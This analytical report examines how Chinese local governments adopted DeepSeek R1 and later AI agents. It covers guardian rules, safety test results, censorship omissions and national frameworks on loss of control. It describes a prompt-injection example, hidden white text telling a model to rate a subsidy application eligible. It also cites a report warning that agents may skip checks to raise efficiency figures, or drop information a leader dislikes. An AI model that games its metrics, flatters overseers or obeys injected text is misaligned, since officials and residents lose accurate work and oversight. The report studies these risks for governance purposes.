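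The city measured the accuracy of its assistant for residents, which gave a wrong answer about one time in ten, and put it online as a trial. The round-the-clock team Thome mentions can restart a server or deal with a complaint, but it could hardly read every answer before a resident does. EyeShenzhen mentions round-the-clock service only as something the model will offer residents.

### Futian's guardians

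Futian's best-known safeguard, a human guardian (监护人) for each AI employee, predates R1. It comes from interim measures that the district issued in September 2024 on "government-assisting intelligent robots", a term that covers software as well as machines. The department that uses the AI employee chooses its guardian. The Legislative Council Secretariat explains that an AI employee cannot make decisions on its own, and that its output takes effect only after the guardian has confirmed it. Sixth Tone quoted Gao Zeng, a deputy director of the district's data bureau, as saying that "the guardian is held accountable" if problems arise, but he did not say what the penalty would be.

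Chinese law uses the same word for an adult who answers for a child. The comparison fits because software cannot pay compensation or lose its job, and the rule assigns responsibility to a person who can. Li said the district wanted to stop officials from blaming the machine. The measures also state a general principle, "whoever uses it is responsible, whoever manages it is responsible".

This partly answers Harari's question about how anyone could terrorise an AI. If Futian's leaders can punish the software's guardian, they do not need to frighten the software itself. But the threat only helps if the guardian can see what the software is doing and stop it.

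The district had also considered what would happen if a system got out of hand. Futian's human resources bureau published its replies to residents' comments on draft measures for "robot employees". The draft almost certainly became the September measures, since both cover robots in government work and both assign guardians. A Mr Liu worried that a robot employee might become uncontrollable and cause loss or injury. The bureau accepted his comment and listed three protections:

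1. Strict control of the algorithm and training of the model would keep the robot within preset limits.
2. Monitoring would detect abnormal behaviour so that staff could step in.
3. In an emergency, safety procedures would stop the service or switch it to a safe mode.

So at least one Chinese district had plans for loss of control months before it adopted DeepSeek. The plans are only weak evidence that fear of losing control holds autocrats back. The concern on record came from a resident, and Futian still connected its system to DeepSeek within a month of R1's release. The plans show that a government can take the hazard seriously and still adopt the technology quickly.

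The first protection is also harder to provide than the other two. A district can limit which files and functions the software around R1 can access, and it can switch the server off, but it cannot be sure how the model will behave, even after further training on local documents.

Rules that require a human signature can have very different effects. The approval form for Shanghai's prosecutors makes it easier to agree with the software. In Futian, a guardian who agrees with a wrong output takes the blame for it, which removes the excuse Niu describes.

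### What the measures covered

The table compares the safeguards with five things that could go wrong.

| Safeguard | Leaks | False answers | Unclear responsibility | Forbidden political content | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local deployment | Keeps files away from DeepSeek | No effect | No effect | Removes the filter on DeepSeek's own servers | Lets the office switch the model off |
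| Government network only | Keeps out the public internet | No effect | No effect | Only officials see the answers | Limits what the system can reach |
| Shenzhen's tests | May find weak points | No results published | No effect | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Futian's guardians | Little effect | Help if the guardian notices | Name a person | Help if the guardian notices | Nothing takes effect until a person confirms it |
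| Futian's other rules | Require data security and staff training | Require regular reviews of service quality | Give duties to departments and suppliers | Not mentioned | Set limits, monitoring and an emergency stop |

Leaks received the most attention, with surprisingly little given to false answers, which every office using a language model has to deal with. Apart from the guardian, Futian's main protection against poor work was a periodic review that would decide whether a department kept its robot. Such a review may eventually remove a bad system, but only after residents have received its mistakes.

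The launch reports from Shenzhen, Longgang and Futian do not mention forbidden political content, although there is stronger evidence that Beijing worries about it than about any of the other hazards. Shenzhen's security tests may have covered it, because Chinese uses the same word for safety and security. Officials may have assumed that a Chinese company's model would already avoid forbidden subjects, and they would have had little reason to mention this in a press release.

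### Could a guardian catch a mistake?

A labour case in Futian shows the difficulty a guardian would face. A man surnamed Hu broke his leg at work and went to arbitration over his compensation. Staff uploaded the record of the hearing, the assessment of his injury and the official finding that it was work-related. The software looked up the relevant rules and picked out key facts such as the amount owed. Staff checked and adjusted these, and the software then produced the ruling. Xinhua reported that all this took less than four minutes, compared with more than four hours to write such a document by hand.

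In four minutes, an official can compare a sum with the injury assessment, or look up an article of law to make sure that the model has not invented it. But reading an 8,000-character hearing record once, at 400 characters a minute, would take 20 minutes. Anyone who finishes in four is trusting the software to have found everything that matters in the record. If the software missed a sentence in which the employer admitted to unpaid overtime, nothing in the draft would show the omission.

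An arbitrator who sat through the hearing might well remember that sentence. So the guardian is a stronger safeguard when the person checking already knows the case than when one guardian confirms work for a whole department. Futian had 70 accounts in 35 government units, covering 240 kinds of task, or three to four per account. Some of the staff were also still learning the basics in February 2025. Li said the question he heard most often was how to operate the AI employees.

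The sorting of residents' requests is harder to reconcile with the rule that output takes effect only after a guardian confirms it. According to the newspaper feature, Futian's tool assigns a request to the responsible office in about a second, which frees people for more important work. Reading and confirming each assignment would take a guardian much longer than that. Either the published speed leaves out the human check, or some requests go unchecked. Skipping the check may be reasonable, since an office that receives a complaint by mistake can usually pass it on, but it would mean that the rule is not being followed.

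Shenzhen's Intermediate Court had a more practical arrangement in its own AI system, which predates R1. The Legislative Council Secretariat reports that the court's software compares information across a case, flags doubtful points for the judge to decide, and keeps a record of corrections. A judge told where to look is more likely to find a mistake than one who has to reread everything, although the software can miss mistakes. In Futian, a record of corrections would have shown whether guardians ever change anything.

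Guardians can stop an error in a document because the document has no effect until someone approves it. They can do much less about a public chatbot's errors, because any correction comes after the resident has read the answer and perhaps acted on it.

### How R1 did on a Chinese safety test

While local governments were installing R1, researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, were testing its safety. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared the full R1 and its predecessor V3 with older Chinese models, using questions based on a Chinese government standard for generative AI.

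In the first part of the test, the models answered multiple-choice questions about which statements or actions were discriminatory, illegal or otherwise unacceptable. In the second, the researchers recorded how often the models refused questions that they should refuse. The table gives the main results in percentages.

| | R1 | V3 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified unacceptable content, all categories | 71 | 84 | 91 |
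| Identified discrimination | 50 | 67 | 87 |
| Identified violations of values | 65 | 92 | 94 |
| Refused risky questions, overall | 68 | 60 | 78 |
| Refused questions about discrimination | 32 | 24 | 60 |
| Refused questions that violate values | 94 | 86 | 91 |

In most rows, the best of the other models was one of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series, which was about a year older than R1. R1 was much better at reasoning than these models, but worse at recognising content that the Chinese standard forbids. It did come first of the twelve models in one category of the multiple-choice test, the one for services with special security requirements, where it scored 95 percent.

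On questions about values, which include national unity and extremism, R1 had the lowest score of any model at identifying violations, yet it also refused to answer most often. An example in the paper suggests part of the reason for this apparent contradiction. Asked whether a man who posted "evidence" that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines was inciting separatism, R1 stated China's official position on the South China Sea instead of choosing yes or no. A marking scheme based on letter answers would count this as a failure, but the response might satisfy a propaganda official. R1's low score therefore probably exaggerates the political risk.

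The model's weakness on discrimination was more serious for a government office. In one case R1 and V3 suggested ways to bring about age discrimination through workplace or social culture, and in another V3 suggested approaching officials with bribes. An official who used R1 to draft a recruitment notice could not rely on it to flag an unlawful condition. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless reported a harm rate of zero for R1 in the refusal test, which suggests they defined harm narrowly.

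Zhang and colleagues also cite an English-language test by a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania, in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. That test measures how well a model resists deliberate misuse, which is a bigger problem for an assistant open to the public than for a drafting tool that only officials can use.

None of these tests examined how often R1 invents facts, the fault most likely to affect an ordinary office, or whether it would resist correction or shutdown. They also covered only the model itself, while many offices connected it to a knowledge base or other software, which could make the answers better or worse.

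The scores apply to the versions of early 2025 and should not be used to judge the newer models that DeepSeek and its competitors have released since. But a downloaded copy of R1 does not update itself, so an office that never replaced its copy still has the model that Zhang and colleagues tested. According to CSET, the national guidelines of October 2025 do not specify how governments should choose a model.

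### What R1 leaves out

R1 also withholds information on political subjects, and officials are unlikely to notice when it does. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) collected 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had censored at least one article. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic, and compared its written reasoning with its final answer. They did the same with 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the assassination of Shinzo Abe.

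R1 gave no answer on 12 of the 646 topics (about 2 percent). On another 72 (about 11 percent), its reasoning dealt with the topic but its answer contained none of the key words in the question. Neither happened with any of the 20 comparison topics. The count of 72 is rough, because checking for key words would wrongly include an answer that used only synonyms and miss one that named the topic and then repeated official slogans about it.

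Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, so their figures do not apply exactly to a copy run in Longgang. Four of the 12 missing answers came with an error message from the service, and a local copy would not have the service's filter. The other omissions may come from the model's training, in which case every downloaded copy has them too. Qiu and colleagues could not rule out that DeepSeek's servers also make changes between the reasoning and the answer.

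Omissions were most common on legal institutions and residents' grievances, politics, and history, and did not occur on technology or the environment. The 12345 hotline exists to collect grievances, and R1 tended to drop references to government accountability. If it did the same when summarising complaints, a mayor might read that residents were unhappy about a building site and never learn that they suspected an official of taking bribes. Qiu and colleagues did not test this, because they asked R1 only for comments on news topics. A city could find out fairly cheaply by comparing a few hundred summaries with the original calls.

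This fault would harm the government itself. The model's output would comply with political restrictions but still leave officials badly informed, much as a nervous subordinate's reports might. A ruler who cared only about content control would see nothing wrong with the model.

Sensitive material often appeared in R1's written reasoning but not in its answer, so an office that displays both could show residents what the answer was supposed to leave out. Hiding the reasoning would prevent this, but officials could then no longer use it to help spot omissions and mistakes.

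### Mistakes in government use

The launch reports from Shenzhen and Futian give error rates but describe no individual mistakes, such as wrong advice to a resident or a ruling that cited an invented law. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told Global Times on 17 February 2025 that government use of AI had not caused any significant ethical problems. He said this one day after Shenzhen opened R1 to its agencies, when it was far too early to know.

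According to Futian's own figures, its tool still missorted some requests, and those residents had no way of knowing that software was responsible. A wrong sum in an arbitration ruling would similarly look like a clerical error, and the person who signed the ruling would be held responsible.

The guardian rule may make such mistakes even less visible, because someone who will be blamed for an error has good reason to look for it but equally good reason to correct it quietly. The offices also publish their results through state media, which gives them little incentive to report failures. The absence of scandals in that coverage is therefore very weak evidence that the systems worked well. One local official did ask, in comments to Xinhua, whether a program that hallucinates could understand what residents wanted, and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

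Figures that depend on the people affected would be more informative. Shenzhen's Intermediate Court reported that its appeal rate had fallen by 24 percent by March 2025, after nine months of using its AI system. Litigants have good reason to object to a bad judgment, so a fall in appeals is a better sign of quality than a satisfaction score. However, the court published the figure itself, and other changes may have contributed to the fall. Futian could publish how often courts overturn arbitration rulings that its AI employees helped to draft.

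## National rules on government use of AI models

When Longgang put R1 online in February 2025, China had no national rules specifically for language models in government offices. It had a regulation on public chatbots, a secrecy law and a set of safety recommendations. Eight months later, on 10 October, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, published guidelines for government use. The guidelines gave leaders in Beijing a chance to issue instructions addressing any fear that officials were installing something nobody could control.

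### What applied when the rush began

China's main regulation on language models was the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Seven national bodies issued the Measures, including the Ministry of Public Security. Article 2 limits them to services that generate text, images or other content for the public. It exempts companies, research institutions, public cultural bodies "etc." that use the technology without offering it to the public. The list does not name government offices, but a tool that only officials use needs no exemption because it is not a service to the public. Haizhu's drafting assistant therefore fell outside the Measures, as did any model that police used to search their own files.

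The Measures appear to cover Shenzhen's policy assistant and the Yongchuan police's enquiry service, because residents read their answers. The Measures define a provider as any organisation that offers such a service, which on a plain reading includes a city government. Providers must take effective steps to make answers more accurate, remove illegal content and handle complaints. They need a security assessment and an official filing only if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and it is not clear that a chatbot explaining housing subsidies can do either.

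The regulation thus did not cover wrong suggestions to detectives, which could do far more harm than the wrong answers to residents that it did cover. One would expect this gap if the government was mainly worried about what the public reads.

Secrecy law applied to officials whatever software they used. It already forbade sending state secrets over the internet without protection, and a 2024 revision extended some protection to "work secrets", internal information that is not classified but could cause harm if leaked. Downloading the DeepSeek app did not break these rules, but pasting a confidential report into it could have.

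TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration, issued recommendations for government departments in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). The framework advised them not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions, to assess the risks before adopting a system, to audit it regularly, to keep it under human control, and to be able to return quickly to manual methods after an accident.

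TC260 also recommended recording each case in which staff rejected the AI's decision and analysing why they disagreed. Such a record would have shown whether Futian's guardians ever changed anything. These records can be used to test the software or to discipline staff. Shanghai's prosecutors also leave a record when they disagree with their system, but they have to explain the difference themselves.

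The 2024 Framework's list of risks includes loss of control, in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and attempts "to seize control from humans". A table matches each risk with technical remedies, and the remedy for this one is emergency controls on AI in key sectors, including government departments. The match is loose, because the table lists the same remedy beside disruption to the social order. Still, a national body had linked loss of control to government systems four months before R1 was released. The Framework's advice had no legal force, and local governments followed it unevenly. Futian had planned an emergency stop, but Shenzhen's published account of its tests doesn't mention one.

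### What the 2025 revision added on loss of control

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the Framework on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) summarises the preface, which states that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" and mentions powerful reasoning models and efficient open models that had made AI easier to deploy. R1 and the smaller models trained on its output fit that description well.

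Jiang quotes a warning that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence and end up "vying with humanity for control". Most of this language was already in the 2024 version, but version 2.0 changes how prominent the risk is and what should be done about it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that loss of control comes first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which calls for humans to keep the final decision. Version 2.0 also recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker would stop a system automatically once it crossed a set limit, and one-click control would let a person stop it.

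The revision also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. A defect in such a model can spread to everything built on it. For instance, every copy of R1 that a city installed would have had the model's weakness at recognising discrimination. The only proposed remedy is to assess such flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

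SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the framework grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on what the system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. R1 would presumably get a lower risk grade when editing notices for one office than when ranking petitioners across a province.

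Sheehan and Singer think the Framework reflects a fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's. The Framework is some of the best evidence that this fear exists in official circles, because it seems to be addressed mainly to Chinese ministries, companies and standards bodies, and only secondarily to foreigners. But Sheehan and Singer also stress that it is not binding. China's binding rules on AI have mostly been about political content, and in their judgment Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk. Geopolitechs' commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also notes that the Cyberspace Administration had not hurried to follow its generative AI rules with new binding law.

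### What the 2025 Guidelines allow

The guidelines for government followed 25 days later. The Cyberspace Administration of China and its co-author describe them as a "basic reference" for departments at all levels. Many provisions use the word "shall", but the guidelines set no penalties for ignoring them and no deadline for offices to comply.

The 2025 Guidelines suggest thirteen uses for large models. Three are services to residents and businesses: answering questions, helping with applications, and matching people with policies they could benefit from. The social governance uses are assisting law enforcement, predicting market risks, and inspecting roads, bridges and pipes with cameras and drones. Office uses are drafting, finding documents and assigning tasks. The remaining four support decisions by warning of disasters, advising in emergencies, assessing policies and reviewing projects.

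Local governments had announced many of these uses in February and March. The most sensitive entry, on law enforcement, covers software that logs case data as officers work, looks for clues, writes case reports, finds similar precedents and recommends how to handle the case. The Chinese term for law enforcement includes market and building inspectors, and the 2025 Guidelines never mention the police by name. Still, finding clues and recommending action would give a model more influence than drafting, which was mostly what police were using DeepSeek for at the time.

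### Who may run a model

Governments at county level and below should "in principle" use the models and computing power of the government above them rather than build their own. Prefecture-level cities follow their province's requirements, and provinces may run a model centrally and offer it over the government extranet.

If the rule had existed in February 2025, it would have applied to Longgang, which is a district. Longgang would have waited eight days, until Shenzhen opened its own copy of R1 to every agency in the city. A remote county might have waited much longer.

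The rule could save a lot of money. China has about 2,800 counties and urban districts. If each bought one entry-level machine for the full R1, at Lin's estimate of 1.5 to 2.5 million yuan, they would spend roughly 4 to 7 billion yuan, and many of the machines would probably be little used. The 2025 Guidelines also propose that companies build and run the systems and that governments pay according to use, so that offices pay little for models they rarely use.

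Sharing a model lets a province correct a fault once for every county, and the province probably has better engineers than a county does. But a fault in a shared model also reaches every county at the same time.

For general tasks such as drafting and answering questions, offices should adopt only market-tested products that have been filed with the internet regulator. The rules do not specify whether a downloaded copy of a filed model still counts as filed after a city has fine-tuned it on local documents. For specialised tasks, including law enforcement, departments may train their own models, and the passage on these tasks does not repeat the filing condition. Departments therefore have more freedom to choose a model for the more powerful uses. This makes sense if filing is meant to control the answers people get from a model, but very little sense if it is meant to keep dangerous systems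 out of government.

### How much human review?

The 2025 Guidelines require departments to strictly enforce a review process when a model serves the public or businesses, but they do not require a person to check everything the model writes. Departments should "reasonably" adopt measures suited to the task and the technology. The measures listed include human review, automatic risk controls and cross-checking between several models, so a city could argue that having two models check each other is enough.

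Comparing two models' answers can help staff find errors. Suppose two models each answer one question in ten wrongly, about as often as Shenzhen's assistant did in testing, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, both would be right on about 810, exactly one would be wrong on about 180, and both would be wrong on about 10. Staff could check only the answers that differed, reading fewer than 200 and missing at most about ten errors. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. If both models relied on the same outdated housing rule in the city's knowledge base, they would give the same wrong answer and nobody would check it.

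The main safeguard for internal work is the "supportive" role that the 2025 Guidelines assign to models, and each department has to define the limits of that role for itself. The Guidelines set no minimum time for reading a draft and contain no rule about what happens to an official who disagrees with the model. Futian's guardian system, which is a year older, is stricter on this point because nothing is supposed to take effect until a named person confirms it.

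Other duties address weaknesses in the early launches. Before launch, departments should test the model's output and the data connected to it, as well as the functions and security that Shenzhen reported testing in February. Model interfaces must warn users of the system's limits, and output must be labeled. Departments should also keep the underlying model updated, so an office that has not updated its copy of R1 since early 2025 would fall short.

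### Secrets, attacks and show projects

The rules on secrets are firmer than those on accuracy. Officials must keep state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models, and departments must install technical "guardrails" to stop them from entering any. The rules also address the risk that harmless facts become sensitive in combination. For example, a model with access to a road closure, a catering order and a change to a guard rota could combine them to reveal a leader's visit to anyone who asked. Departments must verify users' identities and control what they can access, which would be hard to do if several officials shared one account.

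Despite concern about leaks, the 2025 Guidelines do not require local deployment. Under them, departments should use computing power and models available over the internet, as long as secrets are safe. This is cheaper, but it loses part of what Longgang officials had praised most.

Departments must also detect and block attacks on their models. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a company applying for a subsidy might add a line of white text telling the model to rate the application as eligible. Another is resource exhaustion, in which an attacker sends so many demanding requests that the service slows down or fails. Logs and regular audits should help an office find out what happened after an attack.

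The passage on digital formalism reads almost like a description of the rush to adopt DeepSeek. Under the rules, departments should avoid chasing technological leadership for its own sake, building systems without reviewing the need for them, duplicating one another's work and forcing people to use the resulting systems. Beijing now discouraged the approach of the Shaanxi district official who had called AI "not optional but mandatory".

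The table sorts the main duties by the hazard they address.

| Hazard | Duties in the 2025 Guidelines | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Keep secrets out of unclassified models; install guardrails; control access | How to spot secrets assembled from harmless facts |
| False answers | Test before launch; review answers to the public; label output; monitor accuracy | What error rate is acceptable; when a person must check |
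| Forbidden content | Use filed products for general tasks; filter questions and answers; draw on news media to review training data | Whether an adjusted copy of a filed model counts as filed |
| Attacks | Detect and block prompt injection and resource exhaustion | Technical details |
| Unclear responsibility | Assign safety duties; keep logs and audit them | Penalties |
| Waste | Share models; avoid forced or duplicate use; evaluate results | Exceptions for counties |
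| Loss of control | Keep models "supportive"; prepare emergency plans | Shutdown, manual fallback and systems that resist correction |

### No duty to be able to stop a model

The 2025 Guidelines do not require that an office be able to switch its model off or go back to working by hand, and they do not mention systems that resist correction. The nearest provisions are duties to prepare emergency plans for unspecified safety and security risks, and to monitor systems and fix problems. The Guidelines mention taking a model out of service only once, when they extend the secrecy rules to its decommissioning.

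One possible reason is that a shutdown rule would add little for a model like R1. If the model only answers questions, an office can stop it by turning off the server. But the same document encourages departments to explore AI agents and "embodied AI", which means robots and other machines controlled by AI. Stopping an agent can be harder. If it is halfway through changing 5,000 benefit records, cutting the power leaves some residents with the new payment and others with the old one. The office then needs to know which records the agent changed and how to reverse the changes. The required logs would help, but the document does not connect them with agents, and the sentence that encourages agents includes no special conditions.

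Ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission, because the Cyberspace Administration had guided the work on the Framework, whose 2024 version recommends manual fallback and whose 2025 version recommends circuit breakers. Its officials may have meant to leave the engineering to later standards. Even so, they did not treat loss of control as urgent enough to mention in their October 2025 rules for government offices, which do cover prompt injection, duplicated systems and the labelling of output.

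This counts against the claim that fear of losing control slows autocrats' use of AI in general. The "supportive" role offers limited protection because each department decides what counts as supportive.

### Standards and follow-up

Technical standards for government models began to appear before the 2025 Guidelines. The Internet Society of China released its *General Technical and Application Support Capability Requirements for Government Large Models* in July 2025. It is an industry association's standard, so following it is voluntary.

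In January 2026, TC260 circulated a draft of general security advice for AI applications, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*. Its named drafters include data centres or institutes serving the health, education, transport and emergency ministries, along with banks and technology companies. In May, the committee issued ethics guidelines that stress human leadership over AI, but these too are a reference document (Jiang and Shi, 2026, *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*).

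Agents had not received much attention in October, but on 1 July 2026 TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. In *China's new AI rules*, lawyer Sarah Zhao lists three regulatory developments that month, on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI. She sees a shift from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules.

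China is also preparing a binding security standard for AI agents. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) commissions 29 mandatory national standards, including one that sets basic security requirements for agent applications. Unlike the Framework, mandatory standards have legal force in China. The notice only starts the drafting, so it did not yet bind any office using agents.

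In August 2026, TC260 opened a two-month consultation on a national standard for basic cybersecurity requirements for government information systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard*. The standard could eventually affect what government offices are allowed to buy.

Provincial follow-up is harder to trace. Beijing, which ranks as a province, drafted a plan to expand AI in its public services in 2026 and 2027. The Beijing municipal government's *关于《北京市全面深化“一网通办” 推进政务服务数智化发展行动计划（2026—2027年）》的起草说明* says the plan has 19 tasks, including a single knowledge base for all government services, with rules for maintaining it, which is close to what the 2025 Guidelines recommend. The city also plans to introduce agents that advise residents in specialist fields, and AI assistants for hotline staff.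 The city cites an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to advance AI in government safely, prudently and in an orderly way. Beijing's data bureau, one of the best run in the country, therefore took the national documents as a reason to expand its use of AI and organise it better.

There is no known public case of a county dismantling its own model because of the 2025 Guidelines, or of an official being punished for breaking them. This is weak evidence that nobody enforced the rules, because Party organs often correct officials in private. But offices learn from published punishments, and Beijing does not seem to have publicized any.

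### The police remain mostly outside

The Ministry of Public Security helped to issue the 2023 regulation on public chatbots but not the 2025 Guidelines. In 2026 it replaced its rules on police inspections of network security. The new rules cover algorithms and data processing more explicitly, according to MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026). They give the police a larger role in checking other organisations' algorithms. No comparable public rule on the police's own use of language models is known, though the ministry may have issued internal ones.

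China also has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas*. General criminal procedure and data protection rules apply, and the Supreme People's Court issued guidance for the courts in 2022. Training in AI is neither mandatory nor systematic, so a detective who receives a list of "linked cases" from a model may have had no training in how such a list can be wrong.

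China's published AI rules are strictest for chatbots that talk to the public. If national leaders feared losing control of AI, they would be expected to restrict police use most tightly. Secret rules could do this, but they would have to be much stricter than anything Beijing has published for civilian offices.

### Did Beijing rein in the rush or approve it?

The 2025 Guidelines can be read as the central government reining in a rush it considered risky. The county rule, the criticism of digital formalism and the repeated calls for prudence all support this reading. The spending would also have given finance officials good reason to worry. According to the Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, local governments were speeding up DeepSeek projects despite heavy debts, partly to attract investment and show that they were competent administrators.

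On the other reading, the central government approved of the rush to adopt DeepSeek and brought order to it afterwards. The Jamestown Foundation analysis had described the two aims in spring 2025 as using AI for social governance and making sure that it did not replace human control, and had observed that the first was getting far more attention, including from central leaders. By August the State Council had issued its "AI+" plan, which Beijing's municipal government later cited. The 2025 Guidelines then promised funding, recommended thirteen uses and encouraged the use of AI agents, without ordering any office to remove anything.

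The eight-month delay was not much longer than the one for public chatbots, when the Cyberspace Administration took more than seven months after ChatGPT's release to finish its rules. But it had published a strict draft of those rules in under five months, while Baidu was still limiting its chatbot to invited users. The regulator is not known to have published a similar draft for government offices in the first half of 2025, when whole cities were giving their staff access to R1.

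The national rules are better explained as approval of government AI use than as restraint, since Beijing mainly limited local spending and showmanship. A county that follows the rules loses its own server but still gets a model from its province, possibly a better one.

The arrangement also gives a leadership that distrusts its subordinates a reason to want more of them using the model. A county with its own copy of R1 keeps its own records of what officials ask. Once the county uses a provincial platform with logs and audits, the province may be able to see those questions too.

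## Whether caution grew when the systems began to act on their own

In early 2025, R1 could mislead an official, but its answer had no effect until the official acted on it. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools, so it can change a record or send a message before anyone has read what it wrote. Huanqiu's *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* (2026), a state-media commentary, gives mistaken transactions and faulty scheduling of equipment as examples of errors more serious than a wrong answer. If China's leaders fear losing control of AI, their caution should grow as agents come into use, even if chatbots never worried them.

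Caution about agents could come from ordinary concern for data security as well as from fear of losing control, but the two motives lead to different rules. A government worried about leaks will keep unvetted software off office computers but let officials use an approved product that does the same things, while one worried about losing control will limit what any agent may do by itself, whoever made it.

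### Government agents at the end of 2025

The fullest survey is *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a December report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, and Peking University. It defines a government agent as an AI system in government or public services that can perceive its surroundings, decide independently, use tools and carry out tasks. Unlike a language model, which only advises, an agent may vet documents or start an approval procedure within set rules. CAICT and Peking University judged that such agents were at an early stage, with many scattered experiments and little large-scale use.

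People's Zhongke, the company whose researchers had complained about governments copying one another, helped collect the 32 published cases. In them, the offices and suppliers described their own systems. Many of these "agents" mainly answer questions and guide applicants through forms, but some do more.

Hubei Province's social insurance centre uses software to process transfers of workers' pension records. It fetches and checks the information, matches payments to accounts and uploads the result. The centre accepted the system in December 2024, a month before R1's release. The software acts on people's pensions, though with less freedom than the word "agent" suggests, because it imitates a clerk's clicks and follows fixed rules.

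In a development zone in Beijing, 11 specialised agents help inspectors analyse evidence, assess leads, set penalties and write documents. In Chongqing, an agent checks the files on completed incidents to see whether officials solved the problem. Its supplier calls this a step towards "governing the governors", which an autocrat who distrusts his subordinates would have good reason to want.

By late 2025, many offices were combining DeepSeek with other Chinese models. Nanjing's police used it with Alibaba's Qwen, Hangzhou added ByteDance's Doubao, and Xuzhou used Baidu's Ernie alongside DeepSeek and Qwen. R1 was still in use in Shanghai's Baoshan district and in Jinan, which paired it with a specialised government model. Using several models makes it easier to replace one that malfunctions, but harder to work out which one caused a mistake. There is no comparable public list for 2026.

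### What worried the researchers

CAICT and Peking University wrote that governments had to prepare for the possibility that technology might escape human control as agents became more autonomous. In their main example, an office tells an agent to maximise efficiency or satisfaction, and the agent may skip checks, relax its scrutiny of documents or avoid difficult cases. The office's figures would then improve while its service got worse. The researchers also doubted that people could review the agents' work, because agents handle far more of it, and far faster, than any human team.

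They described a second danger, similar to the manipulation of a ruler that Harari warned about. An agent that learns from a leader's reactions may start to leave out information he dislikes. This could happen even if the agent has no ambition, because a record of which reports pleased him is enough to cause it.

The proposed controls fit these worries fairly well. Humans would bear final responsibility, and the law would treat agents as aids to administrative decisions. People would recheck high-risk cases, and offices would begin with contained trials. The researchers also wanted governments to assess how well officials check the output, so that officials do not sign off on it without thinking.

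But the same report recommends giving agents the system permissions their work requires and sharing important data between departments by default, with access controls and audits. It treats the physical separation of government networks as an obstacle because an agent that serves residents over the internet cannot look up their household registration on an isolated network, so an official has to step in. This suggests that runaway agents were not the report's main concern, since an official's involvement would be a safeguard against them.

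The report has no legal force. Several companies that sell AI agents to governments supported it, so its favorable view of agents is unsurprising, and its warnings are somewhat more credible because they go against those companies' commercial interests.

### Futian's "Government Claws"

Futian's 2025 AI employees ran on DeepSeek, and the district released a second version of them on 6 March 2026 (Wei, 2026, *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0*). The district informally calls the new agents "Government Claws", after OpenClaw, a free agent program that had become extremely popular in China.

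Accounts differ on how closely Futian's system is related to OpenClaw. China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) says that the system is equipped with OpenClaw, while Wei writes that a Shenzhen company developed its core, DinTal Claw, independently. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) calls DinTal Claw a localised version of OpenClaw. The difference matters because the central warnings that followed named OpenClaw. None of the three accounts identifies the language model the agents now use.

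The agents can split a task into parts, schedule the work, make decisions, correct their own errors and store what they learn for later tasks. Wei gives the example of complaints about cosmetic treatments. Staff used to spend two weeks to a month sorting thousands of them and writing a report. Now a researcher gives one command, and the system analyses the complaints, looks for causes, compares practices in other cities and recommends improvements.

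At a service centre, an agent also handles applications to change a hygiene licence. It downloads and checks seven documents, then gives staff a report with a recommended conclusion. Wei writes that this takes minutes, while doing it by hand took up to a working day. Much of that day was probably spent in a queue, so the agent may save applicants far more time than it saves staff.

In this example the agent recommends an action and a member of staff decides. Futian also kept its 2024 guardian rule, which requires a named person to verify the results. The agents' new freedom is therefore mostly in how they do a job, and officials still decide the outcome.

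The guardian's task has become harder, though. If the agent judged each of an application's seven documents correctly 98 percent of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would make at least one mistake in about 13 percent of applications. The guardian would see only the finished report. Confirming that report also cannot undo something the agent did while preparing it, such as opening a file it had no reason to read. And because the agent learns from its work, it may behave differently in June than when Futian tested it in March.

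The agents run on the government extranet behind the existing cloud security, which should keep them away from classified files and the police network. The developer says it limited the system to nine basic tools to make it safer and easier to audit. The risk depends more on what each tool can do than on how many there are, since a single tool that can run any command could delete a database. The published accounts do not list the tools or explain which records the agents can change.

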